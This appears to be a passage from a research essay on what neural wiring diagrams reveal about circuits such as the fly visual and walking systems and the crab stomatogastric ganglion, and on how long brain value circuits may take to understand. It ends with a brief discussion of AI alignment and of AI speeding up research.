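The model's neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed a cell type that probably works by releasing others from inhibition. It also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect poor results wherever neuromodulation is extensive or precise timing matters, as in the STG.

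### Adding a task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 64 types of neuron in the pathways that detect motion. They gave all cells of one type the same properties, which left 734 unknown values for a network of 45,669 neurons: a time constant and a resting voltage for each cell type, and a synapse strength for each pair of connected types. They fitted these values by training the network to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from neurons.

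They trained 50 versions and studied the best ten. Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the ten models' typical prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons detect motion.

Models with the real wiring and random values for the unknowns still predicted well whether a cell prefers light or dark, but not which direction of motion it prefers. Training on the task without detailed wiring also gave poor predictions.

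Even together, the wiring and the task did not fully determine how the models worked. In some trained models, a type of T4 neuron preferred upward motion, as it does in flies. In others it preferred downward motion or had no preference. The average error on the task was 5.297 for the group with the correct preference and 5.316 for the group with the reversed one, a difference of less than half a per cent. This is another example of degeneracy, since the models had the same wiring and performed almost equally well but used different mechanisms. One measurement could distinguish between them, because the models with the correct T4 preference also had the correct responses in two of the cell types that provide T4's input.

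Recordings have since shown limits to this approach. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin of Stanford University found that fly visual neurons with similar connections did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin compares connectome models to a pointillist painting, which gives a fair picture overall but not at each dot. Marder notes in the same article that the fly maps lack electrical synapses.

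Training can also hide how little the wiring contributes. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into an artificial network that learns to move a simulated body. In a path-following test, the real wiring steered most accurately and a random network least accurately, but a rewired version of the fly's network was still competitive. Other researchers connected a worm's wiring to a simulated fly body, and the body walked realistically after training. Good performance after training is therefore weak evidence that the wiring specifies the behaviour, much weaker than correct predictions about individual neurons, like those for T4 and T5.

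### A walking rhythm from the wiring

Vision and taste are not rhythms, so these successes might say little about circuits like the STG. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, provide a closer comparison. They simulated 4,604 neurons that control a male fly's front legs, using the equation

τ × dr/dt = [r_max × tanh((a / r_max) × (I + b × Σ w × r_in − θ))]₊ − r.

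Here r is a neuron's firing rate, r_in is the rate of each neuron that connects to it, w is the number of synapses (negative for inhibition), I is input from outside, and b is a constant. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. Every neuron has its own time constant τ, gain a, threshold θ and maximum rate r_max, which makes 18,416 unknown values. The researchers drew these values at random from plausible ranges, based partly on measurements in flies, instead of fitting them, and ran the simulation many times. No model neuron could burst by itself.

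They gave steady input to each of 933 excitatory neurons that descend from the brain. Only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg motor neurons. One of the best was DNg100, which earlier experiments had shown can make even a headless fly walk. Another was DNb08, and when the researchers activated it with light in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically, as predicted.

To find the source of the rhythm, the researchers silenced neurons one at a time and left out any whose silencing did not stop the rhythm. In 62 per cent of 1,024 attempts, this left the same three cells. DNg100 excites the first, which excites the second, which excites the third. The third then inhibits the other two, which removes its own input, so it falls silent and the cycle restarts.

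The rhythm survived random changes of about 10 per cent in the synapse counts, but the model did not coordinate the left and right legs. A second group, guided by experiments on headless flies, searched the wiring and proposed a five-neuron circuit that shares only one cell with the three-neuron one, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026). That group's paper, *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, also reports evidence that each leg has its own rhythm generator. The circuit's exact membership is still uncertain, and real fly neurons may have bursting properties that the model lacks. Even so, the DNb08 result shows that researchers can use wiring to find where a rhythm comes from without fitting any cell properties.

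### Degeneracy in other movement circuits

The walking model also shows a kind of degeneracy. When Pugliese and colleagues repeated the search with a female fly's wiring, most attempts ended with four cells. Two were the same excitatory neurons as in the male, but the inhibitory neuron was different. With only one map from each sex, nobody can tell whether this difference reflects sex, individual variation or errors in the maps. The male network alone also contained several other small circuits that could sustain the rhythm.

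Neurons in the leech heartbeat circuit, like those in the STG, have specialised properties that help generate the rhythm, such as the ability to burst on their own. Different mixtures of channels and synapses could plausibly produce the same heartbeat, but these properties alone don't prove that they do.

A 2026 model by Cattaert and colleagues extends the question to a spinal circuit that moves an elbow with two opposing muscles. In the model, many different commands from the brain produce the same movement. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* argues that this variety counts as degeneracy and not merely redundancy, in which the alternatives are interchangeable. The test is whether solutions that match under one condition differ under another. Powell and colleagues showed in 2021 that the crab's two chewing circuits do. The elbow model concerns arm movements rather than a rhythm,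 but it suggests that degeneracy is not limited to crustaceans or pattern generators.

### When wiring is informative

Wiring often reveals more about a sensory pathway than about a rhythm. Suppose that in a sensory pathway, neuron A excites B, and B inhibits C. If the signals are strong enough to get through, activating A will reduce C's activity whatever the exact strengths of the connections, so knowing which connections excite and which inhibit is enough to predict the direction of the effect.

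Suppose three neurons form a ring in which A excites B, B excites C, and C inhibits A. In a simple linear model where all three have the same time constant, τ, any disturbance dies away if the product of the three connection strengths is below 8. If the product is above 8, the activity oscillates, with a period of about 3.6 × τ just above that threshold. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases. It shows that a rhythm is possible, but the properties of the cells and synapses determine whether it occurs and how fast it runs. The time constants also set the frequency in the fly walking model.

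The density of connections also matters. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct each one from its wiring and its task. The correlation between reconstructed and original activity fell from 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed to 0.38 when 80 per cent did. Knowing the approximate connection strengths raised it above 0.9 at every density. In the three-cell pyloric model, five of the six possible one-way links between cells exist. The networks are too different for a direct comparison, but the pyloric circuit is at the dense end. Its rhythm also seems to depend more on the cells' conductances than on the synapses' strengths, so even accurate strengths would leave much unknown.

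A sensory circuit's behavior can be hard to predict from its wiring. The vertebrate retina mostly passes signals in one direction, but dopamine released around dawn switches its cells from night vision to day vision, partly by closing electrical synapses. Brief visual stimulation can also reverse the direction of motion to which some retinal cells seem to respond most strongly.

Researchers can infer the most from a circuit's wiring when connections are sparse, each is known to be excitatory or inhibitory, and signals flow mainly one way from an identified input. Shared properties across many cells also help, as does knowing the circuit's task, which can narrow the remaining possibilities. Under these conditions, researchers can often use the wiring to predict which neurons respond and whether their activity rises or falls.

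A wiring diagram is much less informative when cells burst or rebound by themselves, when peptides or unmapped electrical synapses carry important signals, or when a circuit's state changes which connections matter. Working out exact timing, or how one particular animal will respond to heat or a drug, usually requires measuring the cells as well.

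## What the ganglion's history implies for the time needed to understand value circuits

Value circuits are the brain circuits that set what an animal finds rewarding, aversive or worth pursuing. In vertebrates, many of them run through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Physiologists have studied the roughly 30 neurons of the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion for more than 50 years and still have work to do. But they were working on several questions, and they answered some of them within a decade, so the ganglion's history doesn't show that circuits with millions of neurons would need centuries.

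### Six questions and their dates

Marder's autobiographical chapter, *Eve Marder*, describes when her laboratory and others took up most of the questions in the table. A question counts as posed when researchers began working on it, and as answered when they had an account that later work mostly kept. Both dates are judgements, and another historian might move some of them by several years.

| Question | Posed | First accepted answer | Still open |
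|---|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect to which? | Late 1960s | 1980 to 1982 | Possible contacts at the circuit's edge, such as those of the AGR neuron |
| How does the pyloric rhythm arise? | About 1970 | About 1980, in outline | How phases stay constant when the speed changes |
| How do modulators change the rhythms? | Early 1970s | 1984 to the late 1980s | How mixtures of modulators act in a living crab |
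| How much do circuits differ between animals? | 1990 to 2004 | 2006 to 2009 | What the full set of values is in any one animal |
| How do neurons keep their activity stable? | About 1990 | 1993 to 1994 | Which molecule compares activity with a target |
| How do circuits adapt to weeks or months of warming? | About 2010 | 2012 for whether they adapt; none for how | Which channels or other parts change |

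There are therefore several reasonable estimates of how long it took to understand the ganglion. The basic rhythm took about ten years, and modulation took 10 to 15. The differences between animals took two to five years counted from the 2004 search of 20 million model circuits, or 16 to 19 counted from 1990, when simulations by Irving Epstein and Marder first suggested that very different conductances could produce similar bursts. Some questions in the table are still unsettled.

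Some later questions arose only because researchers had tried to use earlier answers. In 1992 Marder's laboratory and its collaborators published a model of the crab's LP neuron. It worked about as well as other models of the time, but Marder found it frustrating to build. The currents her group could not measure accurately turned out to be critical. The group also did not know whether to use its best measurement of each current or the average, and whenever it changed one conductance, it had to adjust others to compensate. Marder traces much of her next 25 years of work to these difficulties.

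A real LP neuron somehow solves the matching problem that the modellers could not. For most of a year Marder pressed Larry Abbott, a physicist who had moved into neuroscience, to think about how. He kept replying that it was too hard, then came in one day with the idea of feedback from activity, which became the self-regulating model of 1993. The answer came fairly quickly once someone asked the question. Few biophysicists had needed to explain how a neuron balances all its channels, because they usually studied one type of channel at a time, often in separate laboratories. A forecast of the time needed to understand value circuits has to allow for similar questions that nobody has yet thought to ask.

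The first answer to the stability question also created more work. If feedback holds a neuron's activity at a target, it should tend to cancel any change that a modulator makes. *Activity-dependent neuromodulation and calcium homeostasis cooperate* addresses this conflict with a model that combines both kinds of control, first in single neurons and then in a five-neuron circuit with a fast and a slow rhythm. Researchers had good evidence for each process by the mid-1990s, but they are still working out how a neuron can have both.

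Physiologists can measure the effect of long-term warming well but cannot explain it. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness* reports on European green crabs kept at either 8 °C or 15 °C for at least two months. The crabs kept at 8 °C lost their pyloric rhythm at an average of 33.4 °C, and those kept at 15 °C lost it at 37.4 °C. The warmer water also halved the spread in this limit between animals.

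### Why value circuits could take longer

Marder and colleagues wrote in 2005 that neuroscientists understood even less about how circuits produce cognition than about how cells produce circuit activity. One reason is the number of cells. Nusbaum and Beenhakker had noted in *A small systems approach to motor pattern generation* that this limited research on networks in mammals, although researchers were making good progress on single neurons.

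In Brain Inspired's *BI 130 Eve Marder* (2022), a podcast interview, Marder said she would not know what to look for in recordings from a million cells in the basal ganglia. She would want at least every cell labelled by type, and even then she did not see how she would know that she had the right answer. With the STG, by contrast, she can see the relationships between neurons in the raw recordings before analysing them. She called her difficulty with the basal ganglia a failure of her own imagination and allowed that younger researchers might manage it, so her answer is better evidence about the limits of her method than about the limits of neuroscience.

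A nervous system with few cells can still take a long time to understand. *Mass Spectrometry of Single GABAergic Somatic Motorneurons Identifies a Novel Inhibitory Peptide*, a study of a parasitic roundworm, describes progress on simple nervous systems as slow and their simplicity as "more apparent than real". It attributes this to the many modulators, whose effects researchers have to work out one by one.

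Value circuits also lack most of the STG's practical advantages, including its identified neurons. In a mammal's brain, researchers usually have to work with cell types, which they increasingly define by which genes are active. In *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems of Crabs* (2023), Marder warns that many influences alter gene activity, so sorting cells this way can lead to circular arguments. Suppose hunger changes gene activity in a neuron that responds to food. A researcher who pooled hungry and fed animals might split one cell type into two and conclude that different cells handle hunger and fullness.

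Modulation is likely to be a larger obstacle too, because dopamine, which is central to how animals learn from rewards, is a modulator. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked Marder whether modulators might be easy to model because they act slowly, so that a modeller could set the circuit's state once and then compute only the fast signals. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder, May/June 2020* (2020), she answered that this works only while the network is stationary. On the slower timescale it never really is, she said, because slow processes keep changing what is available to the fast ones.

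Carlsmith also asked whether a modulator acts as a broadcast that a single number could represent. Marder replied that concentration matters too, because a larger release travels farther. A burst of dopamine and a small release could therefore differ both in which cells they reach and in how strongly they affect them.

The most serious difficulty may be deciding what counts as a correct explanation. Marder told Carlsmith that researchers have to know what a circuit does before they can tell which details matter, and that they do not know this for most parts of the brain. She called this "a serious barrier to progress". She still works on a small motor system partly because she knows what it does and can measure whether it is working. In the 2004 search, researchers could accept or reject each model circuit because they had 15 measures of a normal rhythm from lobsters.

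Value circuits have no comparable agreed test. A rat that chooses sugar water over plain food may be thirsty, may like the taste, or may have learned to go to that side of the cage. Three models, each assuming a different cause, could predict the choice equally well. Their predictions would differ only when something changed, for instance when the rat had drunk its fill. Researchers would have to agree on which changes to test before they could say that a model had captured what the rat values.

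Even a good set of tests could miss the effects of earlier stress. In crabs' ganglia, these effects can stay hidden until a new stress reveals them, and Marder suggests in the podcast that post-traumatic stress disorder may work in a similar way. If she is right, two people who respond alike in ordinary tests of fear could respond very differently to a reminder of an old danger.

A value circuit is also harder to study in isolation than the STG, because in a dish it has no food to want and no predator to avoid. In the animal, it also has to retain what it has learned while its cells replace their proteins. Marder can still picture her mother teaching her the points of the compass when she was three, although probably none of the potassium channels in her brain date from then. She considers the survival of such memories one of the great mysteries of the brain. Feedback that holds a neuron's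 activity near a target helps explain how the pyloric rhythm lasts, but not how a particular memory or preference does.

### Why the ganglion's record may exaggerate the delay

In the same conversation with Carlsmith, Marder said that by 1980 neuroscientists had a wiring diagram for the pyloric rhythm and understood fairly well, from first principles, how it worked. That was about ten years after Selverston brought the preparation back from Bermuda. Marder added that a three-phase rhythm is not very hard to model.

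Much of the work since then has been on other questions. Marder uses the pyloric rhythm to study problems that many nervous systems share, such as how the crab keeps its phases constant when every type of channel works at a different speed, or why it has about 30 modulators instead of three. She does not find modelling the rhythm particularly interesting in itself, so those years were not all spent failing to explain it. But Marder also said that in 1980 researchers did not understand how the biology produced the rhythm. Whether the explanation took ten years or much longer therefore depends on how detailed it has to be.

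The field was also small. Nusbaum and Beenhakker counted roughly 15 laboratories, and Marder's laboratory had trained 27 doctoral students and 46 postdoctoral researchers by 2018, after 40 years. If all 15 laboratories had worked on the system for the whole 30 years, they would have put in about 450 laboratory-years, and the true figure must be lower. A field of 150 laboratories could put in that many in three years.

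Such a field would not have finished in three years, because some steps had to wait for others. The 2004 model search prompted Marder's laboratory to measure how much real crabs differ, and the results helped prompt the experiments with heat. More laboratories can speed up work on a question that everyone already recognises, such as mapping connections or testing candidate drugs, but they probably help less with finding the next question.

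Better tools shortened particular steps. The first program for dynamic clamp had to be written in machine language, the processor's own instructions, because the computers of the early 1990s were so slow. Many laboratories now use the method routinely. Chemists once spent years purifying single neuropeptides, until mass spectrometry revealed hundreds of them in the stomatogastric nervous system. This made identifying the peptides much faster, but it left physiologists with far more of them to test.

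### How much detail a useful account needs

The strongest argument for optimism is that some purposes may not require a detailed account. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that researchers can understand much of what the brain computes from only a few biological details. They separate details that constrain the brain's algorithms from those that only support them. In a computer, for example, limited memory constrains which programs can run, whereas the treatment of the silicon is vital to the machine but does not favour one program over another.

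They class overlapping types of ion channel as supporting details, because the overlap helps neurons cope with changes in temperature. If they are right, much of what physiologists spent decades learning about the STG's channels would be unnecessary for understanding a value circuit's algorithm.

One of their examples concerns value directly. Researchers explain the activity of many dopamine neurons with a theory called temporal-difference learning, which uses the quantity

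δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward just received, V is the total future reward the animal expects from a given situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The result, δ, measures how much better or worse things turned out than the animal expected. In the theory, dopamine neurons fire more when δ is positive and less when it is negative, and the animal uses δ to correct its expectations.

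Suppose a light always comes shortly before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 1. When the light comes on unexpectedly, V rises from 0 to 1, so δ is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice arrives, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, because the animal expected it. If the juice doesn't come, δ is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. This account doesn't use ion channels or spike timing, and uses hardly any wiring, yet it makes sense of recordings from single neurons.

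It also leaves out much of what a value circuit does, because the equation takes r as given. It describes how an animal learns to value a light that predicts juice, but not why juice is worth 1, or why it is worth less to an animal that has just drunk. Both depend on the state of the body, and modulators may be hard to ignore there. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* reports that feeding changed how readily a peptide started the chewing rhythm in crabs. If hormones change the worth of food in a similar way, a coarse theory of learning could be correct and still not explain what sets the rewards.

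Whittington and Dorrell also argue that a few constraints can make single neurons easier to interpret, including that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy. Suppose two neurons have to represent two quantities, x and y, which vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. One neuron could represent x and the other y. Or one could represent (x + y) / √2 and the other (x − y + 1) / √2, where the added 1 keeps the rate from going below zero. Both schemes carry the same information. But if energy use is the sum of the two squared firing rates, it averages about 0.67 in the first scheme and 1.17 in the second. A brain that saves energy should therefore tend to give each neuron one quantity, and a researcher could then learn what each neuron represents by recording from it.

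The need to save energy may also reduce degeneracy. Whittington and Dorrell cite simple artificial networks in which many different sets of connections perform the same function, but the function determines the connections when training penalises strong ones. Measurements in crabs give some reason to doubt that real neurons are so tightly constrained. Making and running channels takes energy, as Szűcs and Selverston pointed out, yet conductances vary two- to sixfold between crabs. Marder suspects that a neuron's molecular machinery can keep a value within such a range but could not easily set it to within 5 per cent.

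Marder also has a different view of simplified models. A real neuron with eight types of channel can move smoothly between kinds of activity. She told Carlsmith that a model with only three types tends to jump abruptly between states, and that no one wants a model that falls down or stops breathing as it goes from a walk to a run. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because she also said that how much detail a model needs depends on the question. A coarse model might predict what a calm, hungry animal usually chooses, but fail as the animal becomes frightened or full.

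Whittington and Dorrell acknowledge that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Many of their best examples come from systems with simple, well-defined algorithms, such as the neurons that track which way an animal is facing. They also say that testing the thesis requires knowing what a circuit computes, which Marder finds is unknown for most of the brain.

### What one circuit's history can support

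Because of degeneracy, a circuit has no single correct set of parameters. If this is also true of value circuits, which seems likely, a complete map of one person's circuits would not give the parameters of another person's, and parameters averaged over many people might describe nobody's. Researchers can still hope to find principles that all the working circuits share.

The STG's history includes one failed search for a common principle and one successful search. By 1980 researchers had wiring diagrams for several central pattern generators. Marder recalls that some had hoped for one standard circuit and were upset to find that the diagrams all differed, even when the rhythms were similar. In 1989 Getting proposed that the circuits shared smaller building blocks, such as certain currents and simple patterns of connection, which evolution could combine in many ways.

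Research on homeostatic regulation moved from crustaceans to mammals within a few years. Gina Turrigiano published her experiments on cultured lobster neurons in 1994. She then set up her own laboratory and switched to rat neurons, and in 1998 she and her colleagues reported that these neurons adjust the strength of their synapses according to their activity. Marder considers this kind of regulation the closest thing to a general principle that her laboratory has found, because every neuron has to control its own excitability, even if different neurons use different rules. The principle explains how neurons in a value circuit might remain stable, but not what the circuit makes an animal want.

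The record says much less about how long the work will take. Suppose the times needed to explain two circuits are random draws from the same exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times. The chance that the second circuit takes more than k times as long as the first is then

1 / (1 + k).

There is a 5 per cent chance that the second circuit takes more than 19 times as long to understand as the first, and a 5 per cent chance that it takes less than a nineteenth as long. If the pyloric rhythm took ten years, the 90 per cent range for the second circuit is about six months to 190 years. This generously assumes that the two circuits are equally difficult and that equal numbers of people work on them.

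The choice of example also biases the estimate, possibly in both directions. Physiologists chose the STG because it was unusually easy to study, which suggests that value circuits will take longer. But neuroscientists also cite it because its few neurons proved so hard to explain, so its history may overstate the time needed. The host of Brain Inspired, for example, introduced Marder by saying that her name always comes up in discussions of how hard it is to understand large networks.

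A better forecast would be based on when researchers answered the same six questions in several circuits. Marder lists the retina and some circuits in leeches, worms, flies and electric fish as relatively well understood. In the fly, researchers needed little beyond the wiring to predict many feeding responses, so they reached a coarse account of at least one circuit faster than the STG's full history would suggest. The retina would be a useful comparison because it has many more cells than the STG, but researchers broadly know its function. If work on the retina went faster than its size would suggest, that would support Marder's view that knowing a circuit's function matters a great deal.

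### AI and the pace of research

Neither Marder nor Whittington and Dorrell discuss what AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, would need to learn from value circuits. Carlsmith spoke to Marder about how much computing power would be enough to match human performance, and she said that she does not think about biology in those terms. Whittington and Dorrell discuss the methods that neuroscience shares with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how artificial neural networks work inside. Without knowing what alignment researchers need to learn, we can't tell whether a coarse theory of reward learning would be enough or whether they would need the state of every cell in one person's brain, and these could take very different lengths of time.

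AI has already shortened one step of research on the STG. In 2025, Vetter and colleagues used an artificial neural network to greatly reduce the number of simulations needed to fit the pyloric model to a recording. Whittington and Dorrell suggest that researchers could save more by replacing some costly animal experiments with cheap tests on artificial networks, but they do not test this. Neither the result nor the suggestion shows that AI has helped researchers answer a biological question about value sooner.

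AI could still make the STG's history a poor guide to how long value circuits will take to understand, since people did nearly all the modelling and analysis of the STG. Marder waited most of a year for Abbott's idea about feedback, and the 2004 search ran on a computer cluster for several months. AI systems that propose explanations and build models could shorten both kinds of delay. They could also reduce the number of animals needed by suggesting which experiment would best distinguish between two explanations.

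Other delays come from the animals. Marder's laboratory buys wild lobsters because lobsters take five to seven years to reach legal size. An experiment on slow change lasts at least as long as the change does, and the green crabs had to spend two months at their new temperature before testing. Research on how values form over an animal's lifetime would have the same limit unless a model became reliable enough to replace the animal. Before trusting such a model, researchers would have to compare it with animals that had lived through those changes.
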